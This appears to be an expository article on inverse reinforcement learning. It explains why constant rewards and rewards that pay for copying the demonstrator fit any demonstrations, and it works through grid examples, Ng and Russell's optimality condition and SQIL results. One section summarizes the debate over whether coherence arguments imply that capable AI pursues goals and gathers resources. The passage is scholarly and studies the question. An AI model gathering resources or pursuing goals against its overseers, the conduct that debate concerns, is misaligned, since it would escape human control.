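# Constant and behavior-copying rewards as the simplest explanations of demonstrations

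## What it means for a reward to explain demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward an agent is pursuing from a record of its behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner is given a reward, a number attached to each action in each situation, and searches for behavior that collects as much of it as possible. In IRL, the learner is given demonstrations, which are recorded situations and actions from a task such as driving a car, and looks for a reward that would account for them. Engineers use IRL when a task is easier to show than to spell out in numbers. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give highway driving as an example, because they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward for driving well. The method also works at scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete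 Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project that fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) formalized the problem and identified its main difficulty, which they called degeneracy. A large set of rewards makes any given behavior optimal, so fitting the demonstrations does not determine which reward to infer. The learner needs a further rule for choosing, and an obvious candidate is to take the simplest reward that fits. Whether that rule finds the right reward depends on how "fits" and "simplest" are defined, and each has more than one precise definition.

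### The world model, the reward and the grid

A world model, M, is an environment without a reward. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Adding a reward R(s, a) and a discount factor γ turns M into a Markov decision process. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

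In a small example, the states are the 64 cells of an 8×8 grid, and the actions are moves up, down, left and right. A move into a wall leaves the agent in place, and every other move succeeds. The demonstrator walks from the top left corner to the bottom right corner in 14 moves, the fewest possible, with seven moves right and seven down in some order. The walk ends on arrival. The intended reward, R*, which the designer wants the learner to recover, is 1 for the move that arrives at the bottom right corner and 0 for every other move. Abbeel and Ng ran their first experiments on a larger, noisier version, a 128×128 grid in which 30 percent of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction.

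A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The value V of a state is the expected return from that state onward. The value Q of a state and action together is the expected return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards:

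Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), where the sum is over the possible next states s′.

An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value in every state. Several policies may be optimal, but they all share the same V and Q (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). From here on, V and Q mean these optimal values, with a subscript, as in Q_R, where it matters which reward they come from.

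On the grid, a walker d steps from the goal collects its single reward on the d-th move, so V = γ^(d−1), which is γ¹³ at the starting corner. A step toward the goal has Q = γ^(d−1). Bumping into a wall wastes one move and gives γ^d, and stepping away wastes two and gives γ^(d+1). Right and down are equally good in 49 of the 63 non-goal cells. The other 14 lie along the bottom and right edges and have a single best move. The intended reward therefore has 2⁴⁹ deterministic optimal policies, which trace 3,432 different shortest routes across the grid.

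### Planners and the task of the learner

A reward explains demonstrations only together with an account of how the demonstrator turns rewards into behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this a planner, p, which maps a reward to a policy and contains all of the demonstrator's rationality, irrationality and bias. A perfectly rational planner returns an optimal policy, while a short-sighted one might consider only the next reward. Without some assumption about p, we can't infer anything about R from the demonstrations, because a perverse enough planner could turn any reward into any behavior.

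Given the world model M, the planner p and the demonstrations D, the IRL task is to find a reward R such that p, applied to R in M, would produce D. Keeping the planner fixed is a generous assumption. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no tractable model captures how human preferences produce human behavior, so every planner used in practice is somewhat wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann instead had the learner infer the planner and reward together, and showed that a preference for simplicity does not single out the reasonable pair in that setting. Fixing the planner removes that problem, so any remaining failure comes from the choice of reward alone.

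How much a wrong choice matters depends on what the reward is for. If the aim is only to reproduce the behavior, Skalse and Abate note, the inferred reward need not match the demonstrator's real intentions. Abbeel and Ng say their algorithm is guaranteed to perform about as well as the expert under the unknown reward, but not to recover that reward. But someone who wants to know what the demonstrator is after, or wants a machine to pursue the same thing somewhere new, needs the reward itself. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that many rewards that agree on the demonstrations lead to different actions in states the demonstrator never visited. The grid walk shows the demonstrator's choice in 14 cells and leaves 49 unseen, and two rewards that fit the walk equally well may send a walker who starts in one of those 49 cells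 in opposite directions.

### Three senses of "explains"

The weakest sense, (a), asks only that the demonstrated policy be among the optimal ones. For every state s and every action a,

Q_R(s, π(s)) ≥ Q_R(s, a).

If the learner has a few walks instead of the whole policy, the condition applies only to the states the demonstrator visited. A reward can meet the condition even if other policies are tied with the demonstrated one. Strictly, a planner returns a single policy, so using sense (a) amounts to letting it return all the optimal policies and checking that the demonstrated one is among them.

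Sense (b) replaces ≥ with > for every action other than π(s), which makes the demonstrated policy the only optimal one. On the grid, the intended reward fails to explain the demonstration in this sense, because every shortest walk begins in a corner where right and down tie, so no particular walk is uniquely optimal. A reward that passes would have to break ties that the designer doesn't care about.

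Both of these give a yes or a no. Sense (c) gives a degree. It assumes a noisily rational planner, also called Boltzmann-rational, which picks better actions more often without always picking the best:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β·Q_R(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q_R(s, a′)), with the sum running over all actions a′ available in s.

β measures how rational the demonstrator is. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. In the limit of infinite β, the planner chooses uniformly among the optimal actions. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) brought this likelihood into IRL, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) still uses it to model an agent's inability to optimize its true reward. The probability of a set of demonstrations is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the transition probabilities can be omitted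 because they are the same for every candidate reward and cancel when rewards are compared. The larger a reward makes this product, the better it explains the demonstrations in sense (c).

With the intended reward, γ = 0.9 and β = 10, the planner makes the right move about 60 percent of the time when it is one step from the goal. In the starting corner, the reward is 14 moves away and discounting makes the four Q values nearly equal, so each of the two good moves has a probability of about 28 percent, barely above the 25 percent of random choice. The intended reward therefore makes the demonstrated walk rather improbable at these settings, even though the walk is optimal. A larger β would make the walk more probable, so a claim in sense (c) is always relative to a particular β.

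A close variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, has the same exponential form but computes Q for a demonstrator who gets a bonus for randomizing. Gleave and Toyer say it is the most popular formulation because it treats suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so no demonstration has probability zero. The same is true of the Boltzmann planner. A single suboptimal action therefore rules out a reward under senses (a) and (b), but only makes it less likely under (c).

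The three senses can give different results for the same reward and walk. The intended reward satisfies (a) but not (b), and its score under (c) depends on β and γ. A theorem about the shortest reward that explains a policy may hold in one sense but not another.

### Description length

The standard formal measure of simplicity is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) contrasts a string of 10,000 ones, which a one-line loop can print, with a typical string of 10,000 coin tosses, which has no description much shorter than itself. For a reward, the program takes a state and an action and returns a number. The conditional description length K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. For instance, K(R |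 M) measures only what the reward R adds to a world model M that the learner already has.

Description length can also measure fit. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald (2004) presents the two-part code, which scores a hypothesis H on data D by the sum L(H) + L(D | H). The first term is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis. The second is the number needed to state the data given the hypothesis. It equals −log₂ P(D | H), so data that the hypothesis makes probable take few bits. When fitting a curve to scattered points, for example, a straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large errors to record, while a polynomial of very high degree leaves no errors but takes many bits to state. A curve of intermediate complexity usually gives the smallest total.

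To apply the code to IRL one needs the planner again, because a reward by itself does not assign a probability to anything. With p and M fixed, the total for a reward R is

K(R) − log₂ P(D | R, p, M).

Picking the reward with the smallest total amounts to Bayesian inference with a prior that weights each reward by 2^(−K(R)), so each extra bit of description halves the reward's initial plausibility. A cruder rule is to pick the reward with the smallest K(R) among those that explain the data in sense (a) or (b). This rule leaves out the second term and treats fit as pass or fail.

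All these lengths depend on the programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi limit this dependence with the invariance theorem, which says that for any two general-purpose languages there is a constant C such that, for every x, the lengths of the shortest programs for x in the two languages differ by at most C bits. The proof uses a compiler. Putting a Java compiler written in LISP in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x that is longer by exactly the length of the compiler. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states the same bound for conditional lengths.

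C becomes negligible for long strings, but it may determine which of two small objects counts as simpler, and a reward on an 8×8 grid is very small compared with a compiler. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that the constant can be arbitrarily large, and that someone could devise a language in which a favorite answer has the one-character description "0" while every rival is enormously long. Grünwald notes that on small samples the winning hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of the language's syntax. So saying that one reward is five bits shorter than another means little unless the language is specified. A claim that one reward is never longer than another by more than a fixed amount, however large the world, is more robust. K is also uncomputable. Exhibiting a program proves that K is at most that program's length, but proving that no shorter program exists is in general impossible.

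### Why simplicity looked promising

The hope that short descriptions would lead to the intended reward goes back to the first papers on IRL. Rawat and Rust quote Ng and Russell's view that the reward often gives "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the policy does. Abbeel and Ng went further, writing that the whole field of reinforcement learning rests on the presupposition that the reward, rather than the policy or the value function, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable ...". In support, they pointed to work on human and primate movement, where simple hand-built rewards, such as one that penalizes jerky motion, explain complicated arm trajectories. Ng and Russell also favored simple rewards in their algorithms by adding an adjustable penalty that pushes the inferred reward to be nonzero in only a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes.

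The idea is plausible enough on the grid. The intended reward mentions one cell, and a policy has to give a move for 63. On an empty grid, the policy can also be described briefly, as "right until the wall, then down". But if there are obstacles, any policy that reaches the goal has to steer around them, while the reward is still "1 on arrival".

But a learner that prefers short rewards compares rewards with other rewards, not with policies. For simplicity to single out R*, the intended reward, it must be shorter than every other reward that explains the same walk, and being shorter than the policy does not establish that. One competing reward gives zero for every move in every cell, which makes every walk optimal, including the demonstrated one.

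## The constant reward

The zero reward is a problem outside the grid too. Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal, and in every environment these include all the constant rewards, including zero.

### Ng and Russell's condition

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell start from a policy that the learner knows completely. Their reward depends only on the state, so in a world with n states it is a vector R of n numbers. For each action a, a matrix P_a holds the transition probabilities, with T(s′ | s, a) in row s and column s′, so every row sums to 1. The demonstrated policy takes the same action, a₁, in every state. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that this loses no generality, because one can relabel the actions in each state so that the demonstrated one is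 always a₁.

The value of following this policy forever is the reward in the current state plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads:

V = R + γP_a₁V.

Moving the V terms to one side gives (I − γP_a₁)V = R, where I is the identity matrix. The matrix in brackets has an inverse whenever γ is below 1, so

V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R.

Here V is the value of the demonstrated policy, which equals the optimal value only if that policy is optimal.

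A policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays. Suppose the demonstrator takes some other action a once, in state s, and then goes back to a₁ for good. The departure gains nothing if

R(s) + γ · (row s of P_a₁) · V ≥ R(s) + γ · (row s of P_a) · V.

R(s) stands on both sides and cancels, and a positive γ divides out. Collecting the inequalities for all states and substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

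(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁,

where ≥ must hold in every row. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the condition is both necessary and sufficient. The rewards that satisfy it are therefore all the state-based rewards that explain the policy in sense (a), and no others.

One example is a world with two rooms, A and B, where action a₁ always leads to B and the only other action always leads to A. The matrix condition then reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A), so a demonstrator who always goes to B must find B at least as rewarding as A. Half of all possible reward pairs satisfy this condition, and the constant rewards, where R(A) = R(B), lie on the boundary.

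### Why a constant always fits

Let R equal a constant c in every state. Every policy then collects c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) from any starting state. Each entry of P_a₁V and P_aV is a weighted average of the entries of V, which all equal c/(1 − γ), so the two vectors are equal and the left side of the condition is zero. This doesn't depend on which action a₁ is, so the condition holds for every policy. The same is true when the reward can depend on actions, since a constant reward still makes every Q equal to c/(1 − γ).

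A learner that settles on a constant reward has learned nothing from the demonstrations. A machine trained on that reward could just as well bump into the same wall forever as cross the grid.

The derivation assumes that rewards continue forever, but on the grid the walk ends at the goal, so a nonzero constant reward favors some walks over others. A reward of −1 per move makes the shortest walks optimal because they collect the fewest penalties, while a reward of +1 makes it optimal never to arrive. Both rewards become neutral if the walker keeps receiving them after reaching the goal. Zero is neutral whether or not rewards continue, so on the grid "the constant reward" will mean zero.

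The zero reward is the program "return 0". It ignores the state and the action, so its length doesn't depend on the size of the world. The intended reward has to specify the goal cell, which for an arbitrary cell takes 6 bits on the 8×8 grid and 14 bits on Abbeel and Ng's 128×128 grid. It also needs code to check whether the walker has reached that cell.

A rule that picks the shortest reward that explains the data in sense (a) never returns a program longer than k bits, because the zero reward always qualifies. Fewer than 2^(k+1) programs are that short, and they are the same for every demonstrator. If the language has no shorter way to write a reward than "return 0", the rule returns zero whatever the demonstrations are. Switching languages changes the list of short programs, but the new list doesn't depend on the demonstrator's behavior either. The rule can return the intended reward only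 if that reward happens to be on the list.

### Stricter standards of fit

Sense (b) excludes the constant reward, which makes all actions in a state equally good. If any state has two or more actions, no policy is uniquely optimal.

Under sense (c), the constant reward predicts random behavior. All the Q values are equal, so the Boltzmann formula gives each of the four moves on the grid a probability of 25 percent. Raising β doesn't change this, because no move is better than another even for a perfectly rational walker. The demonstrated walk of 14 moves therefore has a probability of (1/4)¹⁴, or about 1 in 268 million. For any β above zero, the intended reward gives each of those moves a probability of more than 25 percent, so it explains the walk better. That advantage doesn't matter under a pass-or-fail rule, but it can make the intended reward win over the constant one when the learner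 also counts the bits needed to state the demonstrations.

In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) argue that many earlier papers give the false impression that rewards can never be identified, because they cite the constant reward as proof that IRL is ill-posed. A constant reward can explain any behavior by a demonstrator who only maximizes reward, but not any behavior by a maximum entropy demonstrator, who also gets a bonus for randomizing. For the maximum entropy demonstrator, they proved that if actions have deterministic outcomes and the starting state is fixed, complete knowledge of the behavior determines the total reward of every possible trajectory, up to a shared constant. A constant reward then fits only a demonstrator who is indifferent between trajectories.

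Random transitions can bring the problem back. In their counterexample, every action sends the agent to a state drawn uniformly at random, and one state gives 10 more reward than the rest. The agent can't steer toward the better state, so it acts at random, exactly as it would under a constant reward, and observing its behavior can't reveal which state it prefers.

### Rewards that are almost constant

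Under a constant reward, all policies are equally good. Requiring a uniquely optimal policy, as sense (b) does, rules out rewards that are exactly constant but very little else.

If a reward makes the policy uniquely optimal, multiplying it by a small positive number ε shrinks every Q value by the same factor, so each action that was strictly best is still strictly best. As ε approaches zero, the reward gets arbitrarily close to constant while the policy stays uniquely optimal. Komanduru and Honorio replace "greater than 0" in the strict condition with "at least 1", since scaling the reward up can stretch any positive gap to 1.

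Such a reward is easy to build for the grid by choosing the values V first and computing R = V − γP_a₁V from them. The columns x and rows y are numbered from 1 to 8, starting at the top left, and V is set to 10x + y millionths. A step right raises V by ten millionths and a step down raises it by one, while steps left or up lower it and bumping into a wall leaves it unchanged. The uniquely optimal policy is therefore "right until the wall, then down". With γ = 0.9 and a goal cell that the walker never leaves, the reward that produces these values is within 0.00001 of zero in every cell. Swapping x and y gives another reward, just as close to zero, whose uniquely optimal policy is "down until the floor, then right".

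These two rewards differ by less than 0.00002 anywhere on the grid, yet each satisfies sense (b) for its own policy. So rewards that barely distinguish one cell from another can pass this stricter test, while the intended reward fails it because of its ties.

Under sense (c), the scale of the reward does matter. Dividing the intended reward by 1,000 does not change its optimal policies, but at γ = 0.9 and β = 10 it lowers the probability of the right move one step from the goal from 60 percent to 25.03 percent. An almost constant reward therefore predicts almost random behavior unless β increases to compensate.

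However, a reward isn't shorter to describe just because it is close to a constant. A program for ε times R has to specify both R and ε, so counting bits doesn't favor the scaled-down version. Measuring simplicity by the size of the numbers does favor rewards near zero, and many IRL algorithms do this by penalizing the sum of the absolute rewards. Under the strict condition, such a measure has no minimum, because halving any reward that satisfies the condition gives a smaller one that also satisfies it.

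Sometimes constant rewards are the only ones that fit the demonstrations, so the learner has no other reward to choose. In the two-room example, this happens when the demonstrator stays in whichever room they start in. Staying in A requires R(A) ≥ R(B) and staying in B requires R(B) ≥ R(A), so any reward that depends only on the room must be constant. Komanduru and Honorio allow for such cases and restrict their algorithm to problems where a strictly optimal solution exists. They describe the worst case as one in which no nonzero reward makes the policy optimal, but that can't be quite right, since a nonzero constant always does. In the worst case, no reward that varies from state to state makes the policy optimal.

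### The constant reward in recent work

The zero reward is still the standard example of a degenerate solution. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write the reward as a weighted sum of features and observe that setting every weight to zero satisfies the optimality condition for all policies. To avoid this, they turn to feature matching, margins and maximum entropy. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) also mention the all-zero reward and choose maximum entropy, under which that reward would make every trajectory equally likely.

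Zhu and colleagues keep Ng and Russell's own remedy, which combines a preference for wide margins with a penalty on nonzero rewards. But they prove that above a certain penalty weight, the zero reward becomes the best solution again, so they search for a weight just below that threshold. They warn that the solver is also likely to return zero when an expert switches between conflicting subgoals, as in a game where a snake chases one piece of food after another. There may be no single informative reward that fits the whole record, so they split the record by subgoal and infer a reward for each part.

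Fixing the scale of the reward does not rule out constant rewards either. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require rewards to be nonnegative and to add up to 1 over all pairs of states and actions. This excludes the all-zero reward but allows a constant positive one, which on the 8×8 grid would be 1/256 for every move in every cell. To address this, they penalize rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal, and they select the reward under which the demonstrators outperform a weak baseline policy by the largest margin.

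In one experiment, a constant reward would have beaten the reward learned by the maximum entropy method. The researchers trained a language model on demonstrations of arithmetic with five software tools, from five demonstrators who each knew how to use only one tool. They then measured how often the model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one. A constant reward would score 50 percent on this measure. The maximum entropy method reached only 32.3 percent, because it fitted the demonstrators' frequent mistakes, while the researchers' own method reached 70.2 percent.

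Without a restriction on scale, a maximum entropy learner has a different trivial solution, which is not constant. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that one reward with the best possible fit is log π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s. This reward fits the behavior perfectly, but only because it restates the demonstrator's policy. The paper starts from this reward and then normalizes it.

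## The reward that marks the demonstrated actions

The zero reward fits the grid walk because it fits every walk. A reward can also go to the opposite extreme and fit only what the demonstrator did. The recipe is to take the demonstrator's policy and pay for following it. For a deterministic policy π, the copying reward is

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

This definition doesn't involve a goal cell or a shortest route, so it would work just as well for a demonstrator who wandered into a corner and stayed there.

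### Why the demonstrated policy is optimal

No step pays more than 1, so no policy can collect more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Following π collects exactly that much from every state. Now suppose the agent takes some other action once and then goes back to π. It gets 0 instead of 1 on that step and loses nothing afterwards, because the next state, whichever it is, is again worth 1/(1 − γ). Therefore

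Q(s, π(s)) = 1/(1 − γ), and Q(s, a) = γ/(1 − γ) for every other action a.

The difference is 1 in every state, at every discount factor below 1. So π is the only optimal policy, and R_π, unlike the intended reward, explains it in sense (b). The copying reward also does well in sense (c). With β = 10, the Boltzmann planner has a 99.99 percent chance of making each demonstrated move and about a 99.8 percent chance of making the whole 14-move walk. Under the intended reward, the first move alone has a 28 percent chance.

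The choice of planner hardly matters. Armstrong and Mindermann define a greedy planner as one that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Given R_π, it returns π, because the demonstrated action has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. Planners that look five moves ahead, or indefinitely far ahead, also return π. Fixing the planner in advance therefore does not rule out this reward.

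The size of the reward for each demonstrated action matters. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention a looser version in which the demonstrated action earns any positive reward and every other action earns 0. That works for a greedy planner, but a far-sighted one may do better by leaving a state with a low reward for one with a high reward. For the demonstrator with two rooms, who stays in whichever room they start in, such a reward could give 1 for staying in A and 10 for staying in B. At γ = 0.9, staying in A forever gives a total discounted reward of 10, while moving to B and staying there gives 90. Equal rewards for the demonstrated actions avoid this problem, as do unequal ones if the smallest is more than γ times the largest.

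The proof also assumes that the rewards never stop. If the grid walk ends at the goal, a walker one step away earns 1 by arriving. If it steps away and back forever, it earns γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, which is about 4.7 at γ = 0.9. Stepping back and forth beats reaching the goal for any γ above about 0.62. Continuing to give a reward of 1 per step after arrival fixes this. So does subtracting 1 from every reward, so that copying earns 0 and each departure earns −1. The examples below use the first fix.

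### A list, a program or a pointer

The formula for R_π takes the policy as given, but a learner has to write the policy down. It can do this in several ways that agree on the demonstrations but differ elsewhere.

The most literal version of this reward is a list of the observed state-action pairs. For the grid walk, the list has 14 entries. Each listed move earns a reward of 1, and any other move earns 0. In the 49 cells the demonstrator never visited, every move earns 0, so a greedy planner is indifferent between them. A far-sighted planner heads for the nearest cell with a rewarded move, which is usually a cell on the demonstrated walk, and follows the walk from there.

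The learner can replace the list with a program that computes the whole policy, such as "right until the wall, then down", and reward whatever move the program outputs. This covers all 63 cells, but the learner must guess what the demonstrator would do in 49 of them, and many other programs output the same 14 demonstrated moves.

A third option is available if the world model is detailed enough to contain the demonstrator, for instance as a simulated person. The reward can then refer to that part of the model and give a high value to whatever the simulated person would do in the current state. It has to specify where the demonstrator is in the model, but it doesn't need a separate description of the policy. These versions can differ greatly in length, which matters if the learning method favors short rewards.

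### The logarithm of the policy

If a demonstrator sometimes goes right and sometimes down from the same cell, there is no single action for R_π to mark. The trivial solution of maximum entropy IRL, r(s, a) = log π(a | s), applies to such demonstrators.

This reward is a special case of a formula that Cao and colleagues proved for the maximum entropy planner. Let λ be the weight of that planner's bonus for randomizing, and let Q and V include future bonuses as well as rewards. The planner's policy is then

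π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ).

Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Since Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, one can substitute for Q and solve for the reward:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′).

Watching the demonstrator for long enough reveals π and T, but not V. Cao and colleagues showed that V can be any function of the state. Each choice of V gives exactly one reward under which π is optimal and the states have those values. On the 8×8 grid, a reward consists of 256 numbers, one for each of four moves in 64 cells. The policy fixes only three independent numbers per cell, because its four probabilities must add up to 1. That leaves 64 free numbers, one value for each cell.

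Setting V to zero everywhere leaves r = λ log π(a | s). With λ = 1, an action that the demonstrator takes 97 percent of the time has a reward of −0.03, and one they take 1 percent of the time has a reward of −4.6. On average, these negative rewards exactly cancel the bonus for randomizing, so every state has value zero and the planner reproduces the demonstrator's probabilities by optimizing only the current step. Cao and colleagues remark that many IRL methods take π(a | s) to be proportional to exp(r(s, a)), which tacitly assumes a myopic demonstrator of this kind.

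Every action must have a positive probability, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. For the plain Boltzmann planner, which has no bonus, the reward must change slightly, to the action's log probability minus that of the most likely action in the same state, all divided by β. The most likely action then has a reward of 0 and less likely actions have negative rewards, so every state has an optimal value of zero and the planner again reproduces π exactly.

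Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use the same formula for tasks with a fixed number of steps and rewards that may change over time. Because the formula turns any choice of V into a reward that fits, they consider recovering an arbitrary one not particularly meaningful. One of their remedies is to select the reward that changes least often, as a kind of Occam's razor. This doesn't exclude log π if the demonstrator's policy is the same at every step, because log π then never changes. If the policy shifts as a deadline approaches, log π shifts too, and the criterion can instead select a reward that stays fixed throughout.

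### Rohin Shah's construction

So far the demonstrator's behavior has depended only on the current state. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, popularized a version without that restriction, which Grace (2021) restates in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. For any agent, we can define a utility function that gives 1 when the agent does what it in fact does after the entire history of the world so far, and 0 when it does anything else. A robot that lies on the ground twitching then maximizes its utility, because its utility function gives 1 for exactly those twitches.

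In 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* used a related construction to argue that some reward can produce the behavior users intend. The construction rewards an agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H, the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as its users intend. This reward produces the intended behavior if H is not empty. The paper leaves open whether a reward model could represent such a reward or learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

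Shah argued that all behavior maximizes the expectation of some utility function. Knowing that an agent is a utility maximizer therefore rules out no behavior, and does not imply that the agent gathers resources or steers toward any particular outcome. He was responding to the claim that a highly capable AI must pursue goals in the world because coherence arguments show that an agent does best by maximizing expected utility.

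The construction does not show that the twitching robot has this utility function inside it. Grace compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but the quarreling couple will probably agree and drive off. Similarly, an agent whose real preferences conflict may come under pressure to change, even though an observer could describe its behavior as perfectly coherent. Grace also objects that Shah's argument is only about what is possible. A utility function for twitching exists, but few processes that make an agent more coherent are likely to give it that function.

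Grace's objections are persuasive about what sort of AI people are likely to build. They are less helpful for an IRL learner, whose only data is the parked car. The learner needs an assumption about which preferences are likely in order to rank one explanation above the other, and the simplicity rule was supposed to provide that assumption.

### What an agent does with a copying reward

An agent that optimizes R_π copies the demonstrator, including any mistakes. If the demonstrator takes a detour to the goal, each move of the detour gets a reward of 1, and an agent that takes a shortcut misses a point where it leaves the demonstrated route. Any improvement counts as an error, so the agent can match the demonstrator but never do better at the task. More generally, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* notes that methods that need users to know roughly how to do the task don't typically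 lead to strongly superhuman performance.

The list version can lead to worse behavior than imitation. Suppose the demonstrator bumps into the wall once in the starting corner and then walks to the goal as before. The list now has two entries for that corner, the bump and the first real move. Bumping earns a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in the corner, so bumping forever earns as much as crossing the grid. Shah's utility function avoids this because it depends on the history, so it can reward the first bump without rewarding the second.

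When the reward is log π, the agent's behavior depends on whether it also gets the bonus for randomizing. If it does, it makes the same slips as the demonstrator, at the same rate. If it only maximizes the sum of log π, it favors likely actions, so an imitator of someone who slips at random 3 percent of the time may never slip. In that limited sense it can outperform the demonstrator. But it keeps any mistake that the demonstrator makes most of the time, and it gains an incentive to avoid states where the demonstrator is hard to predict. In a state where the demonstrator chooses evenly between two actions, even the best choice gives a reward of −log 2, or about −0.69.

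R_π differs most from the intended reward when the environment changes. The optimality proof for R_π did not use the transition probabilities, so the same policy stays optimal whatever the actions do. If someone swaps the controls for left and right, an agent with R_π keeps pressing "right" and runs into the left wall, collecting a full point each time, whereas an agent with the intended reward learns the new controls and walks to the goal. Under the maximum entropy planner, log π likewise gives the same action probabilities in every environment with the same states and actions.

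How the learner wrote the copy also affects which actions are rewarded when the grid changes. The programs "right until column 8" and "right unless something is in the way, otherwise down" produce the same walk on the original grid. If an obstacle is added to the top row, the first rewards the agent for pushing against it forever, while the second rewards the agent for going around it. A pointer to a simulated demonstrator would reward whatever that person would do on meeting the obstacle. They would probably walk around it, but if it confused them, their confused actions would be rewarded too.

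Cao and colleagues connect this problem to a criticism that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. People decide differently when the rules around them change, so a model fitted to their old decisions may fail to predict the effects of a new government policy. Cao and colleagues also proved that observing a demonstrator pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or in suitable cases under two discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. A copy of the demonstrator's policy from the first environment would usually fail in the second, where the demonstrator acts differently.

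### Paying for imitation on purpose

A copying reward is a sensible tool when an engineer only wants imitation. In *SQIL* (soft Q imitation learning), Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) trained agents on a copying reward close to the list version. The agent starts with expert demonstrations in its memory, each labeled with a reward of 1. It then acts in the environment and stores its own experiences with a reward of 0, even when its actions match the expert's. Each training batch draws half its examples from the demonstrations and half from the agent's own experience, which stops the effective reward for imitation from shrinking to zero as the agent improves.

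The obvious alternative is behavioral cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action in each state and ignores where that action leads. A cloned policy that makes a small mistake can reach a state absent from the demonstrations, where it has no guidance and makes bigger mistakes. SQIL gives the agent an incentive to return to the demonstrated states, because it receives reward only there.

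Reddy and colleagues tested this by starting agents in situations the expert had not shown. In a car racing game, they gave the agents 20 demonstrations and then turned the car 90 degrees, so that it faced off the track. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing game, they gave the agents 100 demonstrations and moved the starting position. They also compared SQIL with GAIL, a method that trains a second network to distinguish the agent's behavior from the expert's and derives the reward from that network's output.

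| Method | Car racing score, usual start | Car racing score, turned car | Lunar landings, usual start | Lunar landings, new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 698 | −45 | 93% | 7% |
| GAIL | −66 | −97 | 93% | 67% |
| SQIL | 704 | 375 | 88% | 89% |
| Expert | 704 | 480 | 89% | 93% |

The cloned driver tended to drive straight into the grass. The SQIL driver made a tight turn back to the road, though no demonstration contained such a turn, and then drove on like the expert. When Reddy and colleagues set γ to zero in Lunar Lander, which removed all information about where actions lead, SQIL still landed 84 percent of the time from the usual start but only 41 percent from the new start. A greedy agent can therefore act much like a far-sighted one in situations the demonstrations cover, but differently elsewhere.

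The problem with episodes that end also appeared in the experiments. One version of GAIL gave only negative rewards, which pushed the agent to finish quickly. In Lunar Lander, where landing ends the episode, that version succeeded 98 percent of the time from the new start, compared with 67 percent for a version without the bias. The researchers attribute its success to the bias happening to suit the task. They do not claim that SQIL recovers the expert's reward, and they list that as future work.

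### Rewards read from a language model

Language models are now the largest systems trained by copying. They write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms used here, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is a policy that gives every possible token a probability.

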